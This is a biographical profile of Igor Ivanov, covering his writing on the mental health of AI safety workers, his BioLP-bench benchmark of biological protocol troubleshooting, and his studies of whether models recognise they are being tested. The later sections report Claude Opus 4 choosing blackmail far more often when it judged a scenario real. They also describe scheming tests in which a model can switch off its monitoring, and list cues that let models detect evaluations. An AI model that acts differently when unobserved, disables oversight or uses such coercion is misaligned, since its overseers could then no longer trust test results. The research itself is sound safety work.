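# Igor Ivanov: from psychotherapy to AI safety evaluation research

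## Psychotherapy for people working on AI safety, and the move into the field

Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist who counselled people working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. He then became a researcher who builds and studies tests of AI models. Most public information about him comes from his own posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where much of the field's debate takes place, and from his preprint on BioLP-bench, a test of biological knowledge. The rest comes from a funding page and some short profiles.

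In 2023, Ivanov was mostly writing about people. His later work, on AI evaluation, uses three technical terms. An evaluation, or eval, is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, whether or not it then behaves differently.

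### From psychology to AI safety

Ivanov dates his interest to June 2022, when a Google engineer announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was conscious. Ivanov read a conversation the engineer had posted, in which LaMDA's replies included claims that it had feelings and feared being turned off, and began to wonder how long people would be able to control such systems. He asked data scientists and technical experts he knew, and most told him it was no big deal. He found their arguments weak, though he acknowledged that sceptics within the AI safety field had better ones.

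He told this story in late 2023, in a published dialogue with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. The introduction describes Ivanov as a psychotherapist helping people who work on AI safety and as an independent researcher in AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer the technology. He called his career change "rough". The competition was fierce, and at times he thought about doing something else, but he compared that to watching YouTube while his house was on fire. His other motives, he said, were that the work was fun, it offered career opportunities, the people were clever, and his ego liked belonging to the good guys.

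In his posts, Ivanov usually calls himself a psychotherapist, and once a clinical psychologist. In a comment under his post *Emotional attachment to AIs opens doors to problems*, he describes himself as a psychologist entering AI policy-making. His posts include little else about his training, and he names no degree, licence or school of therapy in any of them.

Ivanov wrote the attachment post, which he called speculation, while EU institutions were still drafting the AI Act. It starts with companion chatbots such as Replika, whose makers earn money from users' affection. He argues that attachment to an AI is not necessarily harmful in itself, but makes people less guarded against other harms. A lonely user confides things that a thief could later use for blackmail. People take reproaches and advice more seriously from a friend. A trusted chatbot can also change someone's beliefs gradually.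 Ivanov thought the draft Act would miss this because it banned manipulation only when it caused harm. As an example of harm that is hard to define or measure, he imagines a husband who fears that his wife will leave and covertly convinces her that she is too old to find anyone else. One reader objected that people and organisations already exploit attachment very effectively. Ivanov answered that humans are more predictable and less powerful than AI, and usually worse at exploiting attachment.

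*Problems of people new to AI safety* was based on firmer material. Ivanov interviewed 14 people, most of whom had become interested in the field between six and eighteen months before. Only two had a financially stable job in it. Nearly half reported some anxiety or depressive symptoms, from mild to debilitating, and almost half had nobody around them who shared the interest. Several were unsure about having children in a world that might end. Ivanov acknowledged the weaknesses of the sample. He had recruited mostly from one Slack community and had told people in advance that he wanted to hear about their problems, which may have kept contented people away. He also chose not to dwell on percentages because he had so few interviewees. He thought the shortage of mentorship was the most urgent, since the field had far more junior people than it could absorb. He mentioned mental health only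 in passing, and ended by inviting readers to write to him if the prospect of doom was affecting their lives.

### Six patterns among his clients

By August 2023, Ivanov was treating people who worked on AI safety and had begun to group the problems they described. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (Ivanov, 2023) describes six patterns, each through a client's story with an invented name and details altered to prevent recognition. All six have the same background. People in the field think their work may be the most important there is, while most other people hardly care about it. Jobs are scarce, and nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive or whether anyone will be able to control it.

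Alex, an engineer at a company that works against ageing, has lost his sense of meaning. He expects AGI either to destroy humanity or to bring a utopia in which ageing stops. He thinks his job is pointless either way, so he quits. He also wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing. Ivanov regards this as a sharper form of an old problem, the meaninglessness of life. Like existentialist philosophers, he suggests that a person has to rediscover meaning in a world that ultimately has none.

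Bella is troubled by her lack of control, since she does not know whether she has one year or five and can do nothing about it. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious and leaves her feeling that even a professional does not understand her. Ivanov gives no technique for this case, but the story works as a criticism of other therapists, and there is some support for it. In a 2026 podcast from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, described a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy in which the patient weighs the evidence for and against a worry. The exercise often helps someone whose friend has not texted back, but it does little for a person who has already studied the evidence on AI at length and concluded that the danger is real.

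Chang feels alienated. He studies the internal workings of neural networks at an AI company and lives far from the cities where people in the field gather. AI safety has become his identity, and he even has a paperclip tattoo, a reference to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. At his aunt's birthday party, his relatives listen with mild curiosity and move on. Ivanov offers no remedy here either, but to explain the relatives' side, he said in the comments that when people talk to him about global warming, he agrees that it matters and then does not put much effort into it.

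Dmitry is an undergraduate who is always working on AI safety or thinking about it. He burns out, does not at first understand what has happened, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work. Ivanov blames Dmitry's neglect of the rest of his life and his failure to keep AI safety separate from it. Ivanov implies his advice rather than stating it, and one reader who recognised the description asked for a guide to managing the problem.

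Ivanov wrote more about the fifth pattern, feeling not good enough, in a follow-up post, *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*. In the first post, Ezra is a recent graduate who did research on transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models). He finds everyone in the field intimidating, is rejected repeatedly and settles unhappily for a job elsewhere. In the follow-up, Ezra instead has a master's degree in public policy and wins a fellowship at a large AI governance organisation. He stays silent in meetings so as not to look stupid. When he is assigned AI regulation in China, a topic he knows nothing about, he works 80 hours a week rather than ask his supervisor a question. His supervisor praises the result, but he takes the praise for politeness.

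Ivanov's explanation is that Ezra has set himself a goal he cannot reach. Ezra wants to be certain that others approve of him, but he can't control their opinions, so no result is ever good enough. Ivanov mentions childhood as a second cause, for instance parents who showed affection only after an impressive achievement, and leaves that to individual therapy. For the first cause, he suggests that Ezra set goals within his control, such as getting better at spotting weak research papers, and record his progress in a journal. He also recommends mindfulness exercises, because worrying about an audience takes attention away from the task, as it would for a chess player during a match. He warns that long-standing habits take time to change. This is ordinary therapeutic advice, and the post cites no studies for it.

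Francesca, the last of the six, is an academic computer scientist who finds the arguments for existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) solid. She then notices that many leading researchers are not worried and regard those who are as weirdos. She still finds the arguments solid, but social pressure makes her wonder whether she is overreacting. Ivanov's account of her ends there. Of the six cases, her doubt is the hardest to treat as a symptom, because disagreement among experts is a good reason for doubt.

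### How common the problems are, and what causes them

Ivanov qualified the word "specific" in the title of *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* after a reader with no involvement in the field commented that they had all of the problems. He replied that the problems were not unique to AI safety but came up far more often with his clients from the field than with his other clients. He was comparing clients within his own practice, from memory and without numbers. He told Meindertsma that he was working with "several" such clients, that the sample was small and biased, and that he had never classified their problems systematically. People who seek out a therapist known for this subject are also more likely than their colleagues to be distressed by it, and the post ends with an offer of therapy. The sketches are good evidence that each pattern occurs, and a clinician or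 manager could use them to recognise one, but they do not show how common the patterns are. Ivanov also reworked the sketches freely; for example, Ezra's degree changes between two posts.

Three years later, a survey by Greenberg's team for the 80,000 Hours podcast provided some rates. It covered people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider high-impact, about 80 of them according to Rodriguez (2026), the episode's host. Impostor syndrome affected 60% and burnout 59%, so two of Ivanov's six patterns were very common in this group. The most common complaint, at 68%, was difficulty switching off from work, as Dmitry had before his collapse. Loneliness or isolation, Chang's problem, was less common. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026), a forum post about the same survey, reports it at 32% and hopelessness or depression at 29%. Few respondents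 appeared to have a clinical disorder. The respondents chose to take part, and not all of them work on AI, so these figures are rough too.

These findings don't establish what causes the distress. A commenter on the 2026 post compared the survey with studies of young academics and found similar strain. In one study of 302 Australian doctoral students, 42% had frequent impostor thoughts. In *Nature*'s survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered cutting back or leaving. The commenter argued that long hours and insecure careers may explain much of the distress, and that the thought of extinction is a more flattering explanation. Another reader objected that AI safety is well funded and lacks academia's job insecurity. The commenter replied with figures on how many people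 in the field live from one short fellowship to the next. Ivanov's interviews are consistent with that reply, since 12 of his 14 newcomers had no stable job in the field. But they also described dread about the future, and 14 interviews are not enough to separate its effects from those of job insecurity.

### The dialogue with Meindertsma

Ivanov also discussed with Meindertsma why other people do not worry about AI, which he attributed mainly to wishful thinking. A friend of his had just opened an online school to train junior Python programmers, whose jobs he expected AI to take first, and she carried on as if nothing had changed.

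Ivanov thought that even people who accept the danger of AI seldom feel it, and he included himself. He compared this to his experience in Russia, where he lived before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Troops had gathered at the border and Putin was making threats, but only the "weirdos" among his friends expected a war, and everyone else called it sabre-rattling. A couple of days before the invasion, he began to accept that it could happen, "with logic, but not with my heart", and he was shocked when it came. He was in the same position with AI. He could not picture how the catastrophe would unfold, and every scenario he could construct sounded unconvincing, even to him. The story shows that a person can hold a belief without the matching emotion. It is weaker as an argument about AI, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the many threats that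 came to nothing.

Ivanov also discusses the lack of a concrete picture of AI catastrophe in a companion post, *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, where he again uses invented characters. A manager at a technology company keeps quiet for the sake of his career, a scientist copes with fear by denying its cause, and a podcast host cannot take seriously a disaster that nobody can describe to him. One reader had the opposite problem, because his vivid image of an AI apocalypse came from science fiction and made the idea sound silly. Ivanov says in the post that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk, which he leaves aside. This caveat matters because a motive for holding a belief is not evidence that the belief is false.

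Ivanov then turned from denial of AI risk to denial of death in general. People know they will die, but most avoid thinking about it. On this view, avoidance of AI risk needs no separate explanation. Tolstoy did think about death, and at one point considered suicide because life seemed meaningless. Existentialists hold that people facing this dread can create their own meaning and live well by it, as Ivanov had advised Alex to do.

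Meindertsma's best point was that the AI safety field selects for people who compartmentalise. To conclude that AI might end humanity, he argued, a person has to be comfortable with frightening abstractions, and people who are good at that are also good at keeping them at a distance. As a result, many people in the field never feel the urgency that their beliefs would justify. He said that he had thought about AI safety for years without fear, until GPT-4 appeared and he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life. Dmitry's case complicates this, because he burned out when he could not compartmentalise. A therapist wants clients to be able to set the subject aside in the evening, even though a campaigner worries that they have set it aside permanently.

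Both men describe themselves as "doomers", and they admitted at the outset that this made them notice the coping mechanisms of AI optimists more readily than their own. They wrote that a pair of sceptics discussing the delusions of doomers would probably find plenty of material. Ivanov offered one example, suspecting that among doomers, belief in doom makes people depressed and depression in turn makes them readier to believe in doom.

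A later reader who shared most of their outlook disagreed on several points. Ivanov had suggested that the enormous stakes of AI strengthen people's defences. The reader thought that such a large scale leaves people unmoved, and that the death of one loved person affects them more than the death of everyone, as research on charitable giving has found. The reader also did not share Ivanov's pleasure in joining very smart people at work on the most important problem, because they seemed to be failing at it.

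## A benchmark of biological laboratory protocols

In August 2024, Ivanov posted *BioLP-bench: Measuring understanding of biological lab protocols by large language models* on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share papers before peer review. He is the paper's sole author. It introduces a benchmark that measures how well language models can find and correct a mistake in the written instructions for an experiment.

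Biologists call such instructions a protocol. It lists the materials, amounts, temperatures and steps, and the experiment can fail if someone gets a single detail wrong. A beginner usually asks an experienced colleague what went wrong. A language model that could answer as well would save a lot of work in ordinary research, but it would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon, who may have no expert to ask. Researchers call such a skill dual-use. Everyday protocols are enough to test this skill, because legitimate and malicious projects share many techniques.

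### How the test works

Each item is a common protocol containing a mistake serious enough to make the experiment fail. The model should ignore other changes to the protocols that do not affect the result. The items cover 11 techniques, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one of the company's coding models. The techniques include PCR, which copies DNA, and cell transfection, which puts foreign genetic material into cells.

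The harmless changes make the benchmark harder to pass from memory. Models have probably been trained on many versions of common protocols, and without these changes a model could report whatever differed from the usual text without working out whether the difference matters.

The model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list, and another language model, called the judge, decides whether the answer is correct. This is easier than grading most free-form answers because the evaluator already knows what the mistake is. The judge can still accept an answer that is too vague or reject a correct one that is worded unexpectedly, so two organisations that use different judges may get different scores for the same model.

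Ivanov also had people take the test, and they got about 38% right. Developers later compared their models with this human baseline.

### The comparison with ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA is an earlier test of a similar skill. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about biology research that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. For ProtocolQA, the question writers took published protocols and altered or removed a step. The model reads the flawed protocol and a hypothetical outcome of the experiment, then chooses which step to change or add.

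Ivanov expected results on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench to agree, and was astonished when they did not. In an online discussion, he pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored similarly on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%), but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on BioLP-bench (17% and 7.1%). He concluded that evaluators might not be measuring what they think they are. He later pursued a related doubt in experiments on whether models notice that they are being tested.

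Another participant had a simpler explanation: perhaps the questions in Ivanov's test, BioLP-bench, were just twice as hard as those in ProtocolQA. Human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% and 36%, so both did about half as well on BioLP-bench. The participant would have found the results more inconsistent if o1-preview had matched the experts on only one of the tests.

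Ivanov agreed that the o1-preview results were consistent, and said that he had been thinking of Claude and GPT-4o. He also doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable. His budget was small, so he had used graduate students, while LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists. This weakens the other participant's argument, because PhD-level scientists would probably have scored above 38% on BioLP-bench. In that case o1-preview would have matched the experts on ProtocolQA but fallen short of them on BioLP-bench, which the participant had said would be inconsistent.

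Guessing explains part of the disagreement. Suppose that every ProtocolQA question had four options. A test-taker who knew a fraction *k* of the answers and guessed the rest would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, Claude knew about 31% of the answers, GPT-4o 37%, the human experts 72% and o1-preview 75%. These figures are fairer to compare with BioLP-bench scores, because guessing adds almost nothing to those. By this comparison, GPT-4o, o1-preview and the human experts all did roughly half as well on BioLP-bench, which fits the "twice as hard" explanation. Claude did less than a quarter as well, which still doesn't fit.

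Later results show the same thing. Meta tested four models on BioLP-bench and on its own private multiple-choice test of 400 questions about protocols. Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b nearly tied on the private test, at 51.0% and 50.3%. On BioLP-bench, Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5% and gpt-oss-120b 25.0%, with margins of error of about three points. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the newer Grok 4.1 does slightly better than Grok 4 on ProtocolQA but ten points worse on BioLP-bench.

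| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79% | 38% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 7.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 (with reasoning) | 79% | 37% |

A difference in difficulty between benchmarks cannot by itself reverse the order of two models, but chance could explain some of the reversal. The version of ProtocolQA that Meta used has only 82 questions, so the five-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o amounts to about four questions, and the gap between the two Grok models to two or three. The large gaps on BioLP-bench are harder to attribute to chance.

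The answer format probably matters in other ways too. Given a list of options, a model may recognise the right one without being able to produce it, or may rule out the others. ProtocolQA also provides the outcome of the failed experiment, which is a clue to the cause. In BioLP-bench, the model has to search the whole protocol and dismiss the harmless changes, so a tendency to flag them as errors would lower its score, though it might not on ProtocolQA.

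Some evaluators have since removed the answer options from ProtocolQA. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper about the dangers of models that anyone can download, used an open-ended version. xAI did too in 2026, asking models for the single most important mistake in a protocol. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 79.6%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Recent models can evidently do well without answer options, so the lack of options may not be the main reason why BioLP-bench is hard. Testing this would require giving the same models the same protocols, with and without the options and the clue. Until then, a modest version of Ivanov's conclusion is reasonable: both tests measure something about protocols, but a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

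### The SafeBench prize

In April 2025, BioLP-bench won one of eight prizes in SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks that assess or reduce risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, ran the competition with funding from Schmidt Sciences and received nearly 100 entries. Ivanov's benchmark was one of five that won $20,000 each, while the other three winners received $50,000 each.

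The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how easily others could evaluate its measurements, and how beneficial progress on it would be. The last criterion is an odd fit for BioLP-bench, since a model that improves on it also becomes more useful to a bioterrorist. The Center for AI Safety instead emphasised the need to understand such risks before developers deploy a model. None of the three criteria required evidence that a high score predicts success in a real laboratory.

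### xAI's use of the benchmark

xAI used BioLP-bench in 2025 for the purpose that the Center for AI Safety had in mind. Like other AI developers, it publishes a model card with each major model, a document that describes the model and reports the results of tests. Its testers switched off the safeguards that would make the model refuse dangerous requests, so that the scores would reflect what it could do.

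xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August of that year, gives two BioLP-bench scores: 47% for the version that businesses use and 44% for the consumer version. Human experts had scored 38.4%, so xAI described Grok 4's performance at identifying problems in protocols as "superhuman". xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September with a score of 39.0% for a cheaper and faster model. In November, Grok 4.1 scored 37%, just below the human baseline.

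The word "superhuman" was too strong for this result. Grok 4 had beaten a group of graduate students. Ivanov had chosen them because he could not afford more senior scientists, and he had doubts about them himself. The comparison is still informative because graduate students do much of the practical work in biology, but a specialist in one of the 11 techniques might do much better. By November xAI had added a caveat that human baselines from earlier research probably underestimate people with experience in the subject.

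xAI also acted on its biology results. Because of Grok 4's "strong dual-use biological capabilities", xAI added filters against bioweapons-related abuse to all its products. BioLP-bench was only part of the evidence for this. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. That lead was far larger than the one on BioLP-bench, and would probably have justified the filters by itself.

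In 2026 xAI stopped reporting BioLP-bench. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, it kept the other biology tests from the Grok 4.1 card, including ProtocolQA, and gave no reason for leaving this one out. Grok 4 had got fewer than half the items right, well short of the near-perfect scores at which developers often retire a benchmark. The test is also missing from the biology sections of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the Grok 4.6 card. Both cards include the open-ended ProtocolQA, which xAI adopted after dropping Ivanov's benchmark and which requires much the same task.

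### Whether it is "widely adopted"

On his funding page, Ivanov calls BioLP-bench "widely adopted". At least three organisations that build AI models have used it: xAI, Meta and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which included it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Two of the three were testing models for catastrophic risks before release. This is an impressive record for a benchmark that one person made on a small budget.

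Calling BioLP-bench "widely" used is still generous, and it is fairer to say that several major developers have used it. Cybench, a test of hacking skills that won one of the first prizes at SafeBench, had users at the American and British AI safety institutes and at Anthropic by the time of the award, as the Center for AI Safety noted. Meta, xAI and the Shanghai laboratory also used it. BioLP-bench has fewer known users, and xAI, which reported results on it most often, no longer does.

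### Newer tests of the same skill

The scores above don't show how well the newest models would do on BioLP-bench. The four models in Meta's May 2026 report scored from 12.5% to 25.0%, but all of them are well behind the current best. On related tests, recent models do much better than people did. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 79.6% on open-ended ProtocolQA, which is about what human experts scored on ProtocolQA when it was multiple-choice.

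Models still raise false alarms about sound protocols. *BioPRM* (2026) planted errors in protocols and asked models whether each protocol contained one. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna detected 75% of the flawed protocols but also flagged 43% of the sound ones, for an overall accuracy of 64.9%. Ivanov's harmless changes test for the same weakness, since a model that objects to everything is little help to a biologist whose experiment has failed.

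Newer benchmarks also avoid some limitations of his design. *BioProBench* is larger, drawing on 27,000 protocols and containing more than 550,000 questions. BioLP-bench also uses common protocols and its dataset is public, so a model may have been trained on the original protocols, or even on the test itself. None of the three xAI cards with BioLP-bench scores describes a check for this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reduced this risk by having PhD-level experts write down protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. The experts then wrote questions about errors in physical technique, which written instructions often leave out.

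Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones people make. *LabCompiler* (2026) addresses this with two sets of flawed protocols. The researchers introduced the errors in the first set. The second set comes from teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and experts marked the errors the teams had made. As in BioLP-bench, there are no options to choose from. A system has to repair the faults without damaging the rest of the protocol.

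## Experiments on whether models notice they are being tested

In 2025, Ivanov moved from testing what models know about biology to testing whether they notice they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. In one experiment, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone and had it state whether it thought the situation was a test. The model chose blackmail in 6% of the cases where it called the situation a test and in 54% of the cases where it called it real.

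### Claude and the scheming scenarios

Ivanov's first study built on Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations*, a research note from March 2025. Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers or users did not intend. Its researchers searched the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote during these tests for verbalised awareness, meaning remarks about being evaluated. In one version of one test, 33% of the runs contained such a remark. The researchers treated this figure as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

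Two months later, Ivanov and a coauthor with the username dan_moken (2025) tried to find out which features of Apollo's scenarios let models recognize them as tests, and whether editing could hide those features. They published the results on LessWrong as *It’s hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*. In a typical scenario, the model works for a company and learns from an internal memo that the managers' goal differs from the one in its instructions, and that a monitoring system will shut it down if it departs from the managers' goal. It also has access to the file that controls the monitoring. The test is whether it switches the monitoring off.

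The researchers showed each scenario to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was a test. Claude's answers ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.1 to 0.35 for a varied set of the researchers' own real prompts. The researchers then gave Claude's reasons to an editor, also Claude, which rewrote the scenario to look more realistic while keeping the conflict of goals. The ratings stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 even after three to five rounds, by which point the scenarios barely worked as tests. Combining further changes to length, style and plot lowered the ratings only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

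These were the reasons Claude gave most often:

| Reason for suspecting a test | Share of gradings |
|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | 97% |
| Explicit threats to the AI if it disobeys | 89% |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% |
| Embedded documents or emails that people rarely share with an AI | 74% |
| An apparent test of whether the AI keeps to its original instructions | 69% |
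| Resemblance to an attempt to hijack or "jailbreak" the model | 54% |

The contradiction at the top of the table is hard to remove because a test for scheming needs a conflict of goals. Ivanov added in the comments that when the editor no longer had to preserve this conflict, Claude began to mistake the scenarios for real ones, but they no longer tested for scheming. He ended the post unsure whether alignment evaluations could work at all in their current form, and has since called the mainstream way of making them a dead end.

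### Objections to the first study

One commenter, who had worked on evaluation awareness for a bounty programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubted that the probability a model gives of being tested is a good measure of progress. In the commenter's experiments, recent Claude models gave probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 when they found a scenario unrealistic, and 0.1 to 0.3 once it was realistic enough. The commenter had tried only a couple of environments, so this jump may not be general. If answers do jump like this, a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 could be a large step towards the point where the probability drops sharply. Ivanov agreed that Claude's answers need not change in proportion to realism.

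Other readers objected that users almost never ask a model whether a conversation is a test, so the question itself is strong evidence of one. The low figures for real prompts seem to count against this, but one reader suggested that many real prompts are easy to recognise as real because they would be useless as tests. This reader thought the question raises the starting probability of a test from almost nothing to perhaps one half, and the moral dilemma then raises it further.

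The probability a model should give depends heavily on how likely it considered a test before reading the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that such dilemmas are 20 times as common among test prompts as among real ones. A model that starts with a 50% probability of a test should raise it to 20/21, or 0.95, about what Claude gave. A model that starts at 1% should raise it to 20/119, or 0.17. Claude's answer could therefore be sensible and still be a poor guide to what it assumes when nobody asks. Real prompts that contain a serious dilemma would make a better comparison.

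Claude was the only model used as judge or editor, and its double role raised further doubts. One reader pointed out that models recognise text from their own family more easily than other text. Another asked whether an editor that takes a scenario for a test might unintentionally make it sound like one. Ivanov saw no reason why it would, but conceded that it might after the reader mentioned an experiment in which one model passed a preference for owls to another through unrelated data.

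### Five ways to measure evaluation awareness

In September 2025, Ivanov published a second study, this time alone, which compared five ways of measuring evaluation awareness. All five are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. He tested them on GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, using a dataset by Joe Needham and colleagues, whose work built partly on the May post. Half of the 976 transcripts came from benchmarks and half from real conversations. Ivanov used only the system prompt and the user's first message from each.

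The simplest method is to ask the model whether it is being tested. In the binary test, the model responds to the prompt and then classifies the exchange as a test or as real use. Ivanov asked in five different wordings and took the majority answer. In probability estimation, the model gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the exchange is a test, as Claude did in the May study. Ivanov averaged five answers and counted an average of 0.5 or more as "test". With both methods, every model except GPT-5 Mini recognised most of the tests, but also classified most of the real prompts as tests.

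That makes the May result look less secure. Claude's figures of 0.90 to 0.98 were informative only because its figures for real prompts were much lower. Claude was not among the five models in September, so it may well be better than they were at telling tests from real prompts. But an evaluator who asks another model the same question cannot know whether a high answer means anything without also trying real prompts.

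Motivation guessing avoids the word "test". The model responds to the prompt and then explains what the user's real motive was. A judge model, GPT-5 Mini, checks whether the explanation mentions testing, and the final label is the majority result across three wordings. In early trials, the judge labeled about 25% of samples "test" only because the model found the request to guess a motive suspicious. Ivanov told the judge to disregard such reasoning, but the judge still cited it in about 5% of samples, usually alongside other evidence. The method was less lopsided than direct questioning but no more accurate overall, and its accuracy was close to chance. Ivanov presents it as new, although Apollo Research had already asked models for their best guess at why an interaction took place.

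In reasoning-trace analysis, the model works on the prompt without being asked anything extra, and a judge searches its written reasoning for signs of suspicion, such as a remark that the user is probably testing its ethical limits. Ivanov checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and found no clear errors and only two ambiguous cases. The method's weakness is that models seldom write such remarks, so it classified almost every prompt as real, including the tests. Ivanov later commented that a large part of evaluation awareness seems to go unverbalised.

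His last method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Ivanov boosted the first tokens of "evaluation", "test", "deployment" and "real" so that the model would probably begin its response with one of them, and recorded which ranked highest. This avoids leading questions, but most of what it measures is noise. DeepSeek R1 splits "Evaluation" into "E" and "valuation", so for that model he was partly measuring how likely a response was to begin with the letter E. Most providers also reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, which for some models never included any of his four words. Only Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek R1 produced enough data. Qwen's results were close to chance, and DeepSeek's strongly favoured "test".

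Ivanov concluded that none of the methods worked very well. He could not tell whether the methods were at fault or the models had little evaluation awareness.

### What looks like a test

With motivation guessing, the model also gives reasons. Ivanov collected DeepSeek R1's reasons, had another model shorten them to phrases, and grouped the phrases by similarity, first into 200 clusters and then into 15. Two of the 15 were only reactions to his question, and the other 13 make up his classification of the cues that suggest a test.

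Three of the 13 kinds concern security, such as attempts to find vulnerabilities. Two concern bias or offensive content, and two concern artificial or conflicting constraints on the answer. The rest are moral dilemmas, coding exercises, structured reasoning tasks, multi-step work with tools, difficult academic or cultural research, and prompts worded like an assignment. Most of these are subjects rather than flaws in how the prompt was written. This may explain some of the false alarms, since real users also want help with code and research. It also limits what evaluators can fix, since they can't remove the subject they are testing.

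Ivanov released a tool that applies the same procedure to any set of prompts, so benchmark developers can see which features a model finds test-like. He later noted that a model asked a second time why a prompt looks like a test may give a completely different reason. The 13 kinds of cue and the percentages in the May study therefore record only what models mention. To find out what affects their judgement, an evaluator has to change a feature and measure again, as Ivanov and dan_moken did when they removed the conflict of goals.

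### Whether the methods agree

The binary test and probability estimation ask almost the same thing, so they ought to give the same results. Ivanov checked this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two methods agree beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of prompts on which the methods agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each method answers "test". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ivanov's results ranged from 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with DeepSeek R1 at 0.36, Qwen3-32B at 0.39 and GPT-5 Mini at 0.59. To check whether five answers per prompt were too few, he collected 25 from GPT-5 Mini, but its kappa did not change significantly.

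Kappa can be low even when two methods usually agree. If each labels 90 of 100 prompts as tests, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the prompts. If they actually agree on 84, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces this paradox to cases where one outcome dominates, which happens when a rater strongly favours one label. Most of Ivanov's models did favour "test", so the two methods may have agreed often for gpt-oss-120b despite its κ of 0.16. The low κ would still be a bad sign, because when a model calls nearly everything a test, the few prompts it calls real are the only evidence that it can tell the difference. In the example, each method calls ten prompts real, but only two of these are the same.

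Ivanov misnamed another statistic when he tested whether longer transcripts are easier to classify. He calculated the absolute difference between the model's probability and the truth and called it a Brier score, but a Brier score squares that difference. If a transcript is a test and the model gives that a probability of 0.37, his formula yields 0.63, while the Brier score is about 0.40. The wrong name does not refute his finding that Qwen3-32B did slightly better on longer transcripts, but his figures are not comparable with Brier scores from other studies.

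### The project with Jord Nguyen

The comparison was part of a larger plan that Ivanov and Jord Nguyen proposed on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding. They wanted to study black-box methods, white-box methods (which also read a model's internal activations) and combinations of the two. Nguyen had already worked on white-box methods during a research fellowship. The two researchers also wanted to know which measure best predicts that a model will behave differently in a test, for instance by acting deceptively. They expected to spend $4,500 to $8,000 on access to commercial models and $1,000 to $2,500 on computing time.

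Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of both Apollo's March note and Needham's paper, offered $3,000 to get the project started. He thought it made sense, but said he knew nothing about it or its authors beyond the proposal, and he did not commit to further funding.

In a later update, Nguyen listed one result, Ivanov's black-box comparison, and wrote that the money had been spent on access to models. The comparison does not cover combinations of methods or white-box methods, which Ivanov left for future research. Its most serious omission is the link between scores and behaviour, because an evaluator mainly needs to know which score predicts that a model will act differently. Nguyen later mentored a separate project on how models might evade monitors for evaluation awareness.

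### Results from other researchers

Needham and colleagues had drawn a more confident conclusion from almost the same transcripts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best AUROC among Needham's nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools.

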